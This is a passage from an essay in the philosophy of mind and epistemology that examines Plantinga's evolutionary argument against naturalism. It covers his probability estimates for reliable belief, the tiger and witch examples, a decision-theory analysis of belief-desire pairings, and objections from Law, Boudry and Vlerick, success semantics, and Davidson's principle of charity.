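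In his Internet Infidels reply to Draper, Plantinga illustrates this with the first belief in evolutionary history. Bacteria presumably have no beliefs and humans do, so at some point a creature must have had the first one. He supposes that it was an early member of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. A structure in the worm has a physical property that helps produce useful behavior, so selection preserves that property. The same property also gives the structure a content. Plantinga sees nothing in naturalism or evolution to suggest that this content is true. If it is false, the worm still behaves in the same useful way, because it still has the physical property. He applies the same reasoning to every later belief and estimates the probability that any given belief is true at about one half.

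Plantinga says that a theist can expect a higher probability of reliable minds, because God would have arranged the laws of nature so that the brain states that help a creature survive usually have true contents. A naturalist can only say that some laws connect brain states with contents, and Plantinga thinks such laws could just as easily connect useful states with false contents.

One natural reply, which Plantinga credits to the philosopher Tom Crisp, is that a belief's truth best explains why it helped a creature's ancestors. If a map keeps getting travelers home, we infer that it is accurate. Plantinga answers that the belief's physical properties already explain why it helped. He imagines one of his creatures in a bathtub with an alligator. The creature falsely believes that it is sitting under a tree eating mangoes, but its brain sends the right signals to its muscles, and it jumps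 out. For this to work, some state of its nervous system has to respond to the alligator. Plantinga calls such a state an indicator and thinks it need not be a belief. A frog has states that vary with the path of a passing fly and guide its tongue, whether or not the frog believes anything about flies.

Plantinga goes further and says that even where a belief is an indicator, its content need not match what it indicates. Cross gives an extreme example. Suppose the brain state that occurs when predators are near, and makes the creature hide, has the content that no predators are near. The creature would do very well when this belief was false and badly when it was true, because it would then be hiding from nothing. A false belief could therefore be as useful as a true one. But Plantinga is assuming a lot here, since he must think that a naturalist has no reason to consider this content less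 likely than the ordinary one. Many philosophers would say that a state with those causes and effects could not be the belief that no predators are near.

If each belief has a probability of one half of being true, Plantinga can calculate how likely a creature's faculties are to be reliable. He supposes that the creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, meaning that the truth of one does not make any other more or less likely to be true. Its faculties are reliable if at least three quarters of these beliefs are true. The probability of this is the same as the probability of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin.

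For example, four beliefs that may each be true or false have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely patterns. All four are true in one pattern, and exactly three are true in four patterns. The probability that at least three quarters are true is therefore 5/16, or about 31 percent. With 20 beliefs it falls to about 2 percent. For a faculty that has produced 100 beliefs, Plantinga puts it at no more than one in a million.

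With 1,000 beliefs there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.07 × 10³⁰¹. To find how many of them are favorable, we count the ways of choosing exactly 750 true beliefs out of 1,000, then the ways of choosing 751, and so on up to 1,000, and add the counts together. This gives about 7.2 × 10²⁴² patterns, so:

(7.2 × 10²⁴²) ÷ (1.07 × 10³⁰¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹

This is just below the 10⁻⁵⁸ that the mathematician Paul Zwier calculated for Plantinga. The probability is so small because the proportion of heads in a long series of tosses stays close to one half. In 1,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 500 by about 16, while 750 differs from it by 250.

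The result is extremely small because the calculation treats the beliefs as independent. That is a strong assumption, since people infer many of their beliefs from others. Plantinga replies that the probability of R could not exceed one half even if the beliefs were as dependent on one another as possible. This is correct if the beliefs are either all true or all false, but other patterns of dependence could raise the probability to two thirds. For example, there might be a two-thirds chance that exactly 750 beliefs are true, with each belief equally likely to be among them, and a one-third chance that none are. Each belief would still have a probability of one half. Without independence, then, Plantinga cannot derive a tiny probability from the figure of one half alone.

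The two calculations are also hard to reconcile. In the first, Plantinga allowed a probability of 0.9 for reliable faculties if content usefully affects behavior. The second assumes that content does usefully affect behavior, yet its result is below 10⁻⁵⁸. He can reply that he conceded 0.9 only for the sake of argument and later withdrew it. But then 0.41 is no longer his estimate, and a naturalist who rejects the probability of one half for each belief has no reason to accept a figure below 10⁻⁵⁸.

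### What Plantinga kept and what he dropped

In *Evolution, epiphenomenalism, reductionism*, Plantinga (2004) describes his method as dividing naturalism and evolution into cases and arguing that R is improbable or inscrutable in each. This let him replace the argument for one case without rebuilding the rest. The table compares the 2010 chapter with the two 2011 texts, and its account of the later texts follows Cross.

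| Claim in support of the probability premise | *Evolution versus Naturalism* (2010) | *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011) | "Content and Natural Selection" (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs may cause no behavior at all | Yes | No | No |
| The content of beliefs probably has no effect on behavior | Yes, but not if reductive materialism is true | Yes, even if reductive materialism is true | Yes, but not if reductive materialism is true |
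| False beliefs with odd desires can produce useful behavior | Yes | No | No |
| Even if content affects behavior, its truth makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Plantinga never explained why he stopped using the odd combinations of beliefs and desires. Cross considers several possible reasons, including that critics had answered them, that they did not persuade audiences, or that Plantinga no longer needed them. The last is plausible because Plantinga's later argument allows that a man's belief need not be about the tiger at all. The earlier examples were meant to show that a false belief about a tiger could save his life, and in them the belief was still at least roughly about the tiger.

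## Could false beliefs paired with odd desires produce the same behavior?

Plantinga's original argument about false but useful beliefs, in *Warrant and Proper Function*, starts from the commonsense point that beliefs cause behavior only together with desires. A man who believes a tiger is in front of him will run if he wants to live and may stay if he wants to die. Selection therefore acts on the combined effect of beliefs and desires, and a false belief may do no harm if a suitable desire makes up for it.

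### Paul and the tiger

In Plantinga's example, Paul is a prehistoric man who runs from a tiger because he thinks this is the best way to pet it. Plantinga lists several other false beliefs that could have made Paul run and so escape. Paul might like the idea of being eaten by a tiger but think that this one probably won't eat him, and run off to look for a likelier one. He might think the tiger is a recurring illusion, and have resolved to run a mile whenever he sees it to keep his weight down. Or he might think that he is about to run a race and that the tiger is the starting signal.

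These stories explain only one action. Plantinga admits that it is harder to see how most of Paul's beliefs could be false while he still acted successfully, and he answers by making the error systematic. Paul might think that everything is conscious, that everything is alive, or that all the plants and animals nearby are witches. Plantinga also supposes that Paul can think about a tree only under a description that implies it is a witch, so every belief he has about trees includes this mistake. For example, Paul believes that the witch-tree by the river has ripe fruit. His belief is false because the tree isn't a witch, but it still leads him to the ripe fruit.

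Plantinga concludes that for every true belief that helps a creature, we can easily think of a false one that would help it just as much in the same circumstances. He adds that people nearly everywhere hold religious beliefs, which naturalists consider false but useful.

In the tiger stories, a strange desire makes up for a strange belief. The witch believer has ordinary desires, and his error is harmless because nothing he does depends on it. Some objections to the tiger stories therefore do not apply to the witch example.

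### An exact match

Plantinga's tiger stories can look like tricks because he invents each desire to fit a single occasion. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, provides a more exact version. It represents the strength of a person's belief as a probability, and how much he likes or dislikes an outcome as a number called a utility. To find an action's expected value, we multiply the probability of each possible state of the world by the utility of the action's outcome in that state, then add up the results. The person chooses the action with the highest expected value.

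Suppose nine out of ten tigers are hungry, and the first Paul knows this. For him, staying near a hungry tiger has a utility of −100, and running from a sated one has a utility of −1 because it wastes a little energy. Running from a hungry tiger and staying near a sated one both have a utility of 0. The second Paul believes that only one tiger in ten is hungry, but he dreads staying near a hungry tiger nine times as much as the first Paul does and minds a wasted run a ninth as much.

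| | First Paul | Second Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the tiger is hungry | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability that it is sated | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Utility of staying near a hungry tiger | −100 | −900 |
| Utility of running from a sated tiger | −1 | −0.11 |
| Expected value of staying | 0.9 × −100 = −90 | 0.1 × −900 = −90 |
| Expected value of running | 0.1 × −1 = −0.1 | 0.9 × −0.11 ≈ −0.1 |

The expected values are the same (−0.11 is −1/9 rounded), so both men run. The second Paul runs even though he is fairly confident that the tiger is not hungry, and he is wrong about nine tigers in ten.

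This works for any number of states and actions. Write p(s) for the probability of a state s, u(a, s) for the utility of action a in that state, and k(s) for any positive factor. If we divide the probability by the factor and multiply the utility by it, the factor cancels:

[p(s) ÷ k(s)] × [k(s) × u(a, s)] = p(s) × u(a, s)

Every term in the sum stays the same, so the expected value of every action does too. In the example, k is 9 for a hungry tiger and 1/9 for a sated one. If other factors give probabilities that don't add up to 1, we divide each probability by their total. This changes every expected value in the same proportion, so their order stays the same. The method doesn't work for mistaken certainties. If Paul were certain that the tiger wasn't hungry, his dread would add nothing to the expected value, whatever factor we multiplied it by.

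The match also survives learning, provided that the two men agree on how likely each piece of evidence is in each state. Suppose they notice that the tiger has a full belly, and both think this nine times as likely if it is sated as if it is hungry. The first Paul's odds that it is hungry fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so staying is now worth −50 to him and running −0.5. The second Paul's odds fall from 1:9 to 1:81, a probability of 1/82, so staying is worth −900/82, or about −10.98, to him and running about −0.11. Their figures now differ, but both men rate staying as exactly 100 times worse than running. They would also stop running at the same point, when the evidence in total became more than 900 times as likely from a sated tiger as from a hungry one.

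This holds in general because Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood of the evidence in that state and then rescales the total to 1. The factors k(s) still cancel, and the rescaling affects all actions equally. An observer who saw only what the two Pauls did about this tiger could not tell which of them had the accurate belief.

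### What bets reveal

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility: the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which a person receives it. In insurance economics, the idea goes back to Kenneth Arrow in 1953, and economists commonly assume that how much money matters to people depends on their health. State-dependent utility makes it harder to infer a person's beliefs from her choices.

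The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, we can derive a single set of probabilities from them. His theorem assigns each outcome the same utility in every state. The economist Robert Aumann questioned this in a letter to Savage, using an example that *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops in detail. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr. Smith is a surgeon, and she would like to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. But his choices depend on how much he would value money if she died, as well as on his medical opinion.

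Suppose Mr. Smith thinks she is equally likely to live or die, but money would matter half as much to him if she died. A prize of 100 then has an expected value of 50 for him if he bets on her survival and 25 if he bets on her death. He therefore makes the same bets as a man who values money equally in both cases and gives her a two-thirds chance of surviving, so no number of bets for money would distinguish the two men.

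Some changes in utility do show up in bets. In one of Baccelli's variations, Mr. Smith would become more cautious about money if his wife died, so the utility of a sum would then be its square root instead of the sum itself. He gives her death a probability of one half, and another event, which can happen only if she survives, a probability of one tenth. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on the less likely event, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. For a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. A decision theorist could see from this reversal that something was wrong.

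Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences beyond the choices a person can actually make, such as preferences about hypothetical situations. We could also ask Mr. Smith what he thinks. Natural selection has no counterpart to either method, because it acts only on what creatures do. The economic result therefore supports Plantinga's claim that the same behavior can come from very different combinations of beliefs and desires, but it does not show that evolution is equally likely to produce each one.

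### What breaks the match

The second Paul's desires make up for only one error of a particular size. Suppose both Pauls also meet wolves and rightly believe that only one wolf in 200 is hungry. If the danger is the same, the first Paul rates staying at −0.5 and running at about −1, so he carries on gathering food. The second Paul dreads an attack nine times as much and hardly minds a wasted run. He rates staying at −4.5 and running at −0.11, so he flees from every wolf. To match the first Paul, he would need either an equally large error about wolves or a separate set of desires for each kind of animal.

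A new goal causes a different problem. Suppose Paul's child is ill, and a healing plant grows beside the tiger. The plant has a utility of 500, but Paul can pick it only if the tiger is sated. For the first Paul, staying is now worth −90 + 0.1 × 500 = −40, so he still runs. For the second Paul, it is worth −90 + 0.9 × 500 = 360, so he goes for the plant, and nine times out of ten the tiger is hungry. To get the first Paul's result of −40, he would have to value the plant at a ninth of 500, so every new goal would have to come with the right adjustment already made.

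Paul can also check outcomes. If he keeps count of the tigers he meets, he will find that about nine in ten are hungry. If he learns from this and raises his probability to 0.9, his old desires will make him run from tigers that the first Paul would safely ignore. To keep behaving like the first Paul, he would have to treat his own record as irrelevant to the next tiger, and a creature that never learned from such records would do badly in other situations. A Paul who wants a tiger to eat him has a similar difficulty. Cross points out that this Paul would be disappointed again and again, and that we do not feel this way when we escape from predators.

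In *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted* (2011), Law makes a broader version of this objection. He grants that evolution could give a creature an inborn belief that tigers are cuddly and a desire that makes the belief harmless. But reliability is a property of faculties, which keep producing new beliefs. He asks what desires could make an unreliable faculty useful across all the beliefs it might produce.

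His clearest example is a creature that reasons counter-inductively, expecting the opposite of what it has observed. It sees that others who eat stay alive and concludes that eating will kill it. If evolution has also given it a wish to die, it eats, and so it survives. It then notices that those who hunt get food, and concludes that it will get food by not hunting. Since it wants food in order to die, it stays at home, and the wish that had kept it alive now leads it to starve.

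Memory raises a similar problem. Suppose a creature correctly believes that food keeps it alive, but later misremembers and believes that food will kill it. A desire to die would make it eat only after the mistake. Law also distinguishes random perceptual errors from regular ones. If a creature mistakes a tiger for a rabbit today and for a chair tomorrow, no fixed desire could make it respond appropriately both times. If it always mistakes tigers for rabbits, a fear of rabbits would work, at least for making it run away.

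Desires can less easily make up for regular errors in belief when the task is more complicated. Law imagines a team that has to cross a narrow ledge to reach food, with one member distracting a poisonous snake while another jumps over it. He invents a false belief that might work, in which a little man gives a "tickle stick" to anyone who walks along a white line and jumps after 15 seconds. If the member who crosses wants to be tickled and thinks that eating the stick will tickle him, he may eat the food. But if the next meal lies across a chasm that the team has to bridge with a tree trunk, the same belief would lead them to walk off the edge.

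*A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology* (Lemos 2003) quotes a related point about inference that the philosopher Evan Fales had made earlier. In Fales's example, Freddy the caveman is carrying a heavy rock that he believes is light and soft. He also believes that light, soft things kill snakes, so he drops the rock on an adder and survives. Then a warthog charges him. He thinks that dancing on something light keeps warthogs away, so he climbs onto the rock and dances. His errors about the rock and the snake cancel out once, but he has no general way of reasoning from false beliefs to useful actions.

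Law goes too far in saying that no set of desires could make an unreliable form of inference adaptive. The calculation with the two Pauls shows that suitable utilities exist whenever the creature gives the truth some probability, provided the utilities can vary freely from one state to another. But they have to match the creature's errors exactly. The second Paul's desires contain the factor of nine missing from his beliefs, and if his errors changed, his desires would have to change too. Some part of his mind would still have to keep track of how dangerous tigers are. Law's objection is therefore strong for creatures that learn and solve new problems, but weaker for an animal with a few fixed beliefs in an environment that never changes.

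### Could evolution reach these pairings?

Fitelson and Sober object that Plantinga treats every mind we can imagine as available to selection. A zebra with a machine gun could fend off lions, but no ancestral zebra had one, so selection could not favor it. Similarly, a false belief could be as useful as a true one but never have occurred among our ancestors. Plantinga would need to show that such beliefs did occur, and Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think he could. Their objection exposes a gap in his argument, but it does not prove that reliable minds were likely, since that also depends on which variants occurred.

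Marques Segundo criticizes the same inference from what is possible to what is probable. A color-blind animal could be the fittest in its population, but nobody would conclude from this that evolution probably favored color blindness. Biologists would compare animals that actually differed in color vision, and he thinks we should compare belief-forming mechanisms in the same way.

The order in which traits evolve also matters. Law considers a creature that perceives the shapes of objects correctly but always mistakes their positions. He thinks it would most naturally evolve accurate perception first, then a mechanism that assigned false positions, along with new desires to compensate. Since accurate perception already produced useful behavior, he asks what the creature would gain from the later changes.

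In the example of the two Pauls, the intermediate stage could be very harmful. Suppose the first Paul has a son who inherits his desires but, through a mutation, believes that only one tiger in ten is hungry. The son will stay beside a tiger once the real chance that it is hungry falls to about 45 percent, whereas his father will stay only when it is below 1 percent. A son with only the altered desires would keep running until the chance fell to about one in 8,000, wasting a great deal of time. Large changes in belief and desire would therefore have to occur together. Small changes could accumulate, because a slight error does little harm and a later change in desire might offset it. But the result would be no better than the mind the family started with, so selection would not favor it.

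Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, make a related point about adaptive path dependency, which means that a lineage's past evolution limits what can help it later. Plantinga often notes that bacteria and other simple organisms flourish without beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick answer that most organisms also flourish without wings, but birds now depend on theirs. They argue that once a lineage uses beliefs to guide its actions, those beliefs need to be at least roughly true in the situations that matter for survival.

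The comparison with wings is a good answer to the remark about bacteria, but a weaker one to the odd pairings. The second Paul also uses his beliefs to guide his actions, and they guide him well enough as long as his desires fit. Boudry and Vlerick must also claim that such pairings are hard for evolution to produce or easily disrupted, and the arguments of Law and of Fitelson and Sober support that claim.

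### The witches

The witch believer largely avoids Law's objection. He wants food and safety, as other people do, and he is right about which trees have fruit and which animals bite. On the ledge, he believes a snake-witch is in his way and jumps at the right moment. At the chasm, he helps lay a witch-tree across the gap.

Plantinga answered Fales with a similar case, a tribe whose members believe that God created everything else and who can refer to things only by phrases such as "the tiger creature approaching me", where "creature" means something created by God. He assumed Bertrand Russell's theory of such phrases, on which "the tallest man in Boston is wise" means that there is exactly one tallest man in Boston and he is wise. If there is no God, there is no tiger creature, so the belief that the tiger creature is dangerous is false, and so is every other belief the tribe has about its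 surroundings. Its members can still reason successfully, because their premises and conclusions contain the same false element.

For this to work, the false element must make no difference to what people do. If Paul thinks that witches punish anyone who eats their fruit, he will go hungry. He must also be unable to separate the false element from the rest of the belief. If he believes that a dangerous witch-tiger is approaching, he can infer that something dangerous is approaching, which is true. Cross notes that we seem able to separate our own beliefs in this way. If Paul can too, he gains a true belief for each false one. By a simple count, only half of these beliefs would be true, less than the three quarters that Plantinga requires, but Paul would have all the accurate information he needs about tigers and fruit.

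The objection about evolutionary paths applies more strongly to the witch cases. Lemos accepts that creatures could get on well with many false beliefs, but he doubts that our early ancestors had any beliefs about what God had created. They more likely had beliefs such as "That's dangerous" or "That's food", whose truth doesn't depend on whether God made the thing. Humans later came to believe in witches and spirits, but it is much less likely that these ideas were there from the start and left people unable to think of a tree simply as "that".

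The witch cases therefore avoid Law's objection but only partly avoid the objection about evolutionary paths. They show that a creature could survive with many false beliefs, but only if it was right about whatever its actions depended on. A naturalist who took these cases seriously would have reason to doubt beliefs that don't affect what anyone does, but much less reason to doubt that there is a tiger in front of her.

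## Does what a belief is about depend on the behavior it causes?

Plantinga's later argument no longer requires Paul's false beliefs to be about the tiger. He grants that some state of Paul's brain must respond to tigers and make him run, but argues that this state, considered as a belief, could have any content. The belief's usefulness would then be no evidence that it is true. Several philosophers reply that a belief gets its content partly from the behavior it causes, so a useful belief is unlikely to be about something irrelevant.

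### Indicators and beliefs

Even very simple organisms have indicators, states that vary reliably with something else. In "Content and Natural Selection", Plantinga gives the example of marine bacteria that do badly in the oxygen-rich water near the surface. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward, so the magnets guide the bacteria to deeper water with less oxygen. Similarly, structures in the human body respond to blood temperature and make us shiver or sweat. Plantinga does not think such indicators are beliefs, just as he does not think a thermostat believes that the room is cold.

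An animal could therefore respond correctly to predators without believing anything. But suppose the brain state that responds to tigers is also a belief. We would expect it to be the belief that a tiger is near, but Plantinga thinks materialism gives us no reason to expect this. Cross explains that, on Plantinga's view, the state might occur only when a tiger is around and make the animal run, yet be the belief that it is raining or that unicorns exist.

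Plantinga makes the same point against functionalism, the view that a mental state's typical causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. He imagines a frog with only one belief, a neural structure that predators activate and that makes the frog flee. As far as he can see, this causal role leaves the content open, so the frog might believe that 2 + 1 = 3. A second belief, which makes the frog flee faster as the predator gets closer, might be that 2 + 1 = 5. He is right that functionalism in its general form doesn't specify which roles go with which contents, but it doesn't follow that every content fits every role equally well.

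### The hidden assumption

Plantinga concludes in his 2011 book that the content of a useful belief "might be true, but might with equal probability be false". Cross argues that this conclusion assumes, though Plantinga never quite says so, that all ways of assigning contents to brain states are equally likely. For any assignment, there is an inverted one that gives each state the opposite content, so a belief that is true on the original assignment is false on the inverted one. If the two assignments are equally likely, the belief has a probability of one half of being true, however useful it is.

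Plantinga's argument works only if strange assignments of content to brain states are as likely as the ordinary ones, not just possible. Suppose a certain brain state occurs only when a tiger is near, and its content must be either that a tiger is near or that no tiger is near. If the first content is nine times as likely as the second, the belief has a 0.9 probability of being true.

Plantinga's figure of less than 10⁻⁵⁸ for a thousand beliefs also requires assignments that invert some beliefs and not others, in every possible pattern. If the only possible assignments were the ordinary one and its complete inversion, a creature's beliefs would be mostly true or mostly false together, and the probability of reliable faculties would be about one half. In an irregular assignment, one brain state might be the belief that a tiger is on the left, while a very similar state, which occurs when a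 tiger is on the right, might be the belief that no tiger is on the right. Nothing in materialism suggests that such irregular assignments are as likely as regular ones.

If having a content is itself a physical property, the assignment of contents to brain states could not have been different, just as water could not have been anything other than H₂O. Plantinga accepted this in a 2010 podcast with Stephen Law, but said that the one possible assignment was still no more likely to yield true beliefs than false ones. Cross points out that if only one assignment is possible, the objective probability of reliable faculties might be zero, one or anything in between, depending on which assignment it is. Equal probabilities can then express only our ignorance of the correct assignment. A naturalist with some reason to think that certain contents suit a brain state better than others is not ignorant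 in this way.

### The thirsty walker

Law argues in his 2012 paper that we do have such a reason. He imagines a thirsty man who will survive only if he walks five miles south, to the nearest water he can reach. Some structure in his brain, combined with a strong desire for water, makes him walk there. Law thinks anyone who understands what beliefs are can see that this structure is much more likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south than the belief that the water is five miles north or that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. He calls this a conceptual constraint on content.

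Law uses an invented scoring system to illustrate how such a constraint could work. A state has a certain content if its properties earn at least 30 points. Causing a particular behavior in a particular situation earns 20 points, and another property, unrelated to behavior, earns 15. A state with both properties scores 35 and has the content. If it also causes a certain other behavior, it loses 12 points, and at 23 it no longer has the content. Behavior therefore only partly determines content. This makes Law's claim weaker than functionalism, and he thinks even someone who took beliefs to be states of an immaterial soul could accept it.

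The most surprising part of Law's argument is that selection could favor true beliefs even if semantic epiphenomenalism were correct and content caused nothing. His reasoning has three steps:

1. A structure that makes thirsty people walk five miles south probably has the content that there is water five miles south.
2. People with this structure survive if there is water five miles south, and die if there isn't.
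3. The structures that survivors have are therefore likely to be true beliefs.

None of these steps assumes that a belief's content made anybody walk. Selection acts on the walking, and the structures that cause useful walking tend to have true contents. If the man has no idea of miles or compass directions, he may believe only that water is "thataway", but that belief is also true.

According to Cross, Plantinga replied in the podcast that he saw no such constraints. The philosopher Calum Miller defended him in 2015, arguing that Law begs the question, because a constraint that makes useful beliefs likely to be true is roughly the claim that our faculties are reliable. Miller's objection seems too quick, because Law's constraint links a content to a kind of behavior and does not mention truth. Whether the walker's belief is true also depends on where the water is and on the fact that people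 die without water.

A better objection is that Law assumes the man wants water without saying what makes his desire a desire for water. The man might instead walk south because he dreads water and believes it is to the north. Law needs constraints on the contents of desires as well as beliefs, and his paper does not supply them.

### Is Plantinga's picture of content incoherent?

Boudry and Vlerick agree with Law and add that Plantinga's view of content, which they call "arbitrary content labelling", is incoherent. Plantinga had compared a belief's content to a ball's being a birthday present, which doesn't affect whether the ball breaks a window. Boudry and Vlerick answer that we can make almost any object a birthday present, but we can't make just any brain state the belief that there is water five miles north.

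They compare it to swapping the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of an old calculator. The calculator works as before, but this doesn't show that it would give the same results if the keys had different meanings. What a key stands for depends on how it is connected to the rest of the machine, and a user would soon notice that the key marked "3" doesn't really stand for 3. Similarly, they argue, if someone wants to avoid dangerous things and has ordinary background beliefs, a brain state that doesn't dispose her to avoid a snake cannot be the belief that the snake is dangerous.

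The calculator example supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. If the machine could only add, we could take every number to stand for its double. Entering 3 + 4 and getting 7 would then mean that 6 + 8 = 14, which is also correct. A multiplication key would rule out this interpretation, since 3 × 4 = 12 would mean that 6 × 8 = 24, which is false. The connections therefore limit what the keys can stand for, and they limit it more in a machine that can perform more operations. A simple animal might likewise have states with no single exact content. But this does not help Plantinga much, because the adding machine's sums are correct under both interpretations.

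Boudry and Vlerick also accuse Plantinga of switching between two questions. Sometimes he asks what would happen if a brain state had different content, and sometimes what would happen if it had the same content but were false. If an early human believes that a mushroom is not poisonous, he eats it whether his belief is true or false. Plantinga is therefore right that the truth of the belief does not affect the behavior, but it does affect the result, since the man is poisoned if he is wrong.

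This is a good answer as long as the belief is about the mushroom. If the state that makes him eat were a belief about arithmetic, its falsehood would not harm him. Both criticisms therefore depend on the link between content and behavior that Plantinga rejects. Boudry and Vlerick show that his position differs greatly from how we ordinarily attribute beliefs, but the charge of incoherence will not persuade someone who denies that the link is part of the concept of belief.

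### Truth as the condition for success

Success semantics offers a more exact account of the link. In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous; otherwise the chicken misses a meal. Ramsey suggested calling this behavior a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because that is the condition under which it is useful.

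J. T. Whyte added desires to this idea in "Success Semantics" (1990). He defined a belief's truth condition as whatever guarantees that the actions the belief causes, together with any given desire, will fulfill that desire.

Suppose a state of Ann's brain makes her open the fridge when she wants to drink a beer. To find the content of the state, we ask what must be true for her action to succeed. If she only wanted a cold drink, lemonade in the fridge would be enough. But the same state also makes her open the fridge when she needs beer for a stew, and send a guest there when he asks for one. The condition that makes all these actions succeed is that there is beer in the fridge, so this is what she believes. The more of her desires we consider, the more exactly we can identify the content.

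Whyte also offered an account of desires in a 1991 paper. Roughly, a desire is for whatever normally makes it go away and reinforces the behavior that brought this about. This account fills the gap in Law's argument, because the thirsty man's desire goes away when he drinks. It also counts against the story that Paul wants to pet the tiger. If his urge to run normally stops once he has escaped, and escaping makes him more likely to run next time, then he wants to be safe.

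The theory also gives a new answer to the example of the witch believer. When he picks fruit from what he supposedly thinks is a witch-tree, he succeeds if the tree has fruit, whether or not it is a witch. On Whyte's definition, he therefore believes only that the tree has fruit, which is true. But many people really have believed in witches, and a theory that leaves out of a belief's content everything irrelevant to practical success has trouble explaining how they could.

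The American philosopher Robert Brandom criticized the theory in "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994), mainly because actions depend on many beliefs at once. Ann may be right that there is beer in the fridge but fail to get any because she is wrong about where the kitchen is. We could say that her actions will succeed if all the relevant beliefs are true, but she will still fail if the fridge door is stuck. We could add a belief that nothing will go wrong, but this is close to a belief that the action will succeed, so its truth would guarantee success whatever the other beliefs were.

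People can also succeed because of false beliefs. Suppose a passenger thinks her train leaves at 9:00, when it leaves at 9:10. Her watch is ten minutes slow, but she believes it is right. She reaches the platform when the watch shows 8:58, which is really 9:08, and catches the train, although she was wrong about both the timetable and the time. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the theory against Plantinga, because once several beliefs are involved, Whyte's definition implies only that true beliefs lead to success. To show that our successful ancestors had true beliefs, a naturalist needs the converse, that success comes from true beliefs.

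The naturalist can reply that errors rarely cancel out in this way when a creature uses its beliefs in many combinations. Imagine a walker who knows three stretches of path and must judge the total length of any two of them correctly to carry the right amount of water. If his errors about the three lengths are a, b and c, he succeeds on every journey only if

a + b = 0, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0.

The first two equations make b and c equal, and the third then makes both zero, so a is zero as well. In this example, he can therefore succeed on every journey only if all three beliefs are true. Real creatures can tolerate small errors, and some of their beliefs affect only a few actions, so the argument is strongest for beliefs they use often and for many purposes.

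Fulfilling desires is also not the same as surviving, since people often get what they want and are worse off for it. To argue from adaptive behavior to true beliefs, the naturalist must add that creatures usually want things that help them survive and reproduce. This is plausible for hunger and fear, but it means the link between usefulness and truth depends partly on how desires evolved.

### Interpretive charity

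The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued for a more general connection between belief and truth. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he asked how someone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter could work out what the speaker's sentences meant if she knew his beliefs, or work out his beliefs if she knew what the sentences meant, but at the start she knows neither. Davidson proposed that she assume his beliefs are mostly true. If he assents to "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, and usually not otherwise, she should take the sentence to mean that it is raining.

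Davidson thought this principle of charity was more than a useful method, because if we could find no interpretation on which most of a creature's beliefs were true and consistent, we would have no reason to regard it as having beliefs at all. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), he added that in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever normally causes it. A state that tigers regularly cause could then hardly be a belief about unicorns.

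If Davidson is right that no creature can have mostly false beliefs, then Plantinga's imagined creatures must have mostly true ones, since Plantinga says they have beliefs. Natural selection would only need to produce creatures with beliefs, and it would not also have to favor true beliefs over false ones.

Daniel Dennett defended a similar view in "True Believers" (1981), but based it on predicting behavior. He suggested that we treat an animal as a rational agent, attribute to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs and what it has been able to perceive, and predict that it will act on them. Any system whose behavior we can reliably predict in this way counts as having those beliefs. We attribute a false belief only when we have a special explanation for it, such as poor light or a trick. This method would settle the case of the two Pauls, who behave identically toward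 the tiger. Knowing that nine out of ten tigers are hungry and that Paul has met many tigers, we would attribute to him the accurate belief and the desires that go with it.

It is less clear that the method would discover a fact about Paul. Stephen Stich, an American philosopher of psychology, objected that charity makes it hard to describe ordinary mistakes. He and Dennett discussed a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents and gives 11 cents in change for a quarter instead of 13. The boy has obviously made an error, but no set of beliefs makes it fully rational. Dennett accepted that in such a case there may be no exact fact about what the boy believes. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich also cited experiments in which people repeatedly make the same mistakes in logic and probability. A principle that kept us from calling these people mistaken would conflict with the evidence.

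These cases do not refute the weaker claim that most beliefs must be true, since people who reason badly about probability are still right about where they are and what they had for breakfast. Stich's other, deeper objection was that we interpret other people by making them similar to ourselves, which is different from making them right. If the interpreter is also an evolved creature with false beliefs, agreeing with her does not guarantee truth. Davidson tried to answer this worry by imagining an interpreter who knew everything about the world. He argued that she would still have to interpret us charitably, so she would find most of our beliefs true. But this argument persuades only those who already accept that charity determines what people believe, rather than merely helping us find out what they believe.

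Stich also argued that our usual way of assigning contents to beliefs is only one of many, and that we have no obvious reason to value beliefs that are true on this assignment over beliefs that are "true" on another. A naturalist who defines content so that useful beliefs are true might therefore establish less than she wanted. This worry seems weak for beliefs about tigers and water. If the state that guides Paul away from tigers occurs when tigers are near and combines sensibly with his other states, it is hard to see what more he could want from a true belief about tigers.

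Charity also has a narrower scope than the argument requires. Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs, so his version doesn't apply to frogs or worms. Even for humans, it guarantees only that most beliefs are true. A person with 90 true beliefs about her surroundings and 10 false ones about the ultimate nature of reality easily meets Plantinga's standard of three quarters. Charity can therefore support the claim that our faculties are reliable overall, but it leaves open whether naturalism is one of the true beliefs.

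### Could anyone believe naturalism?

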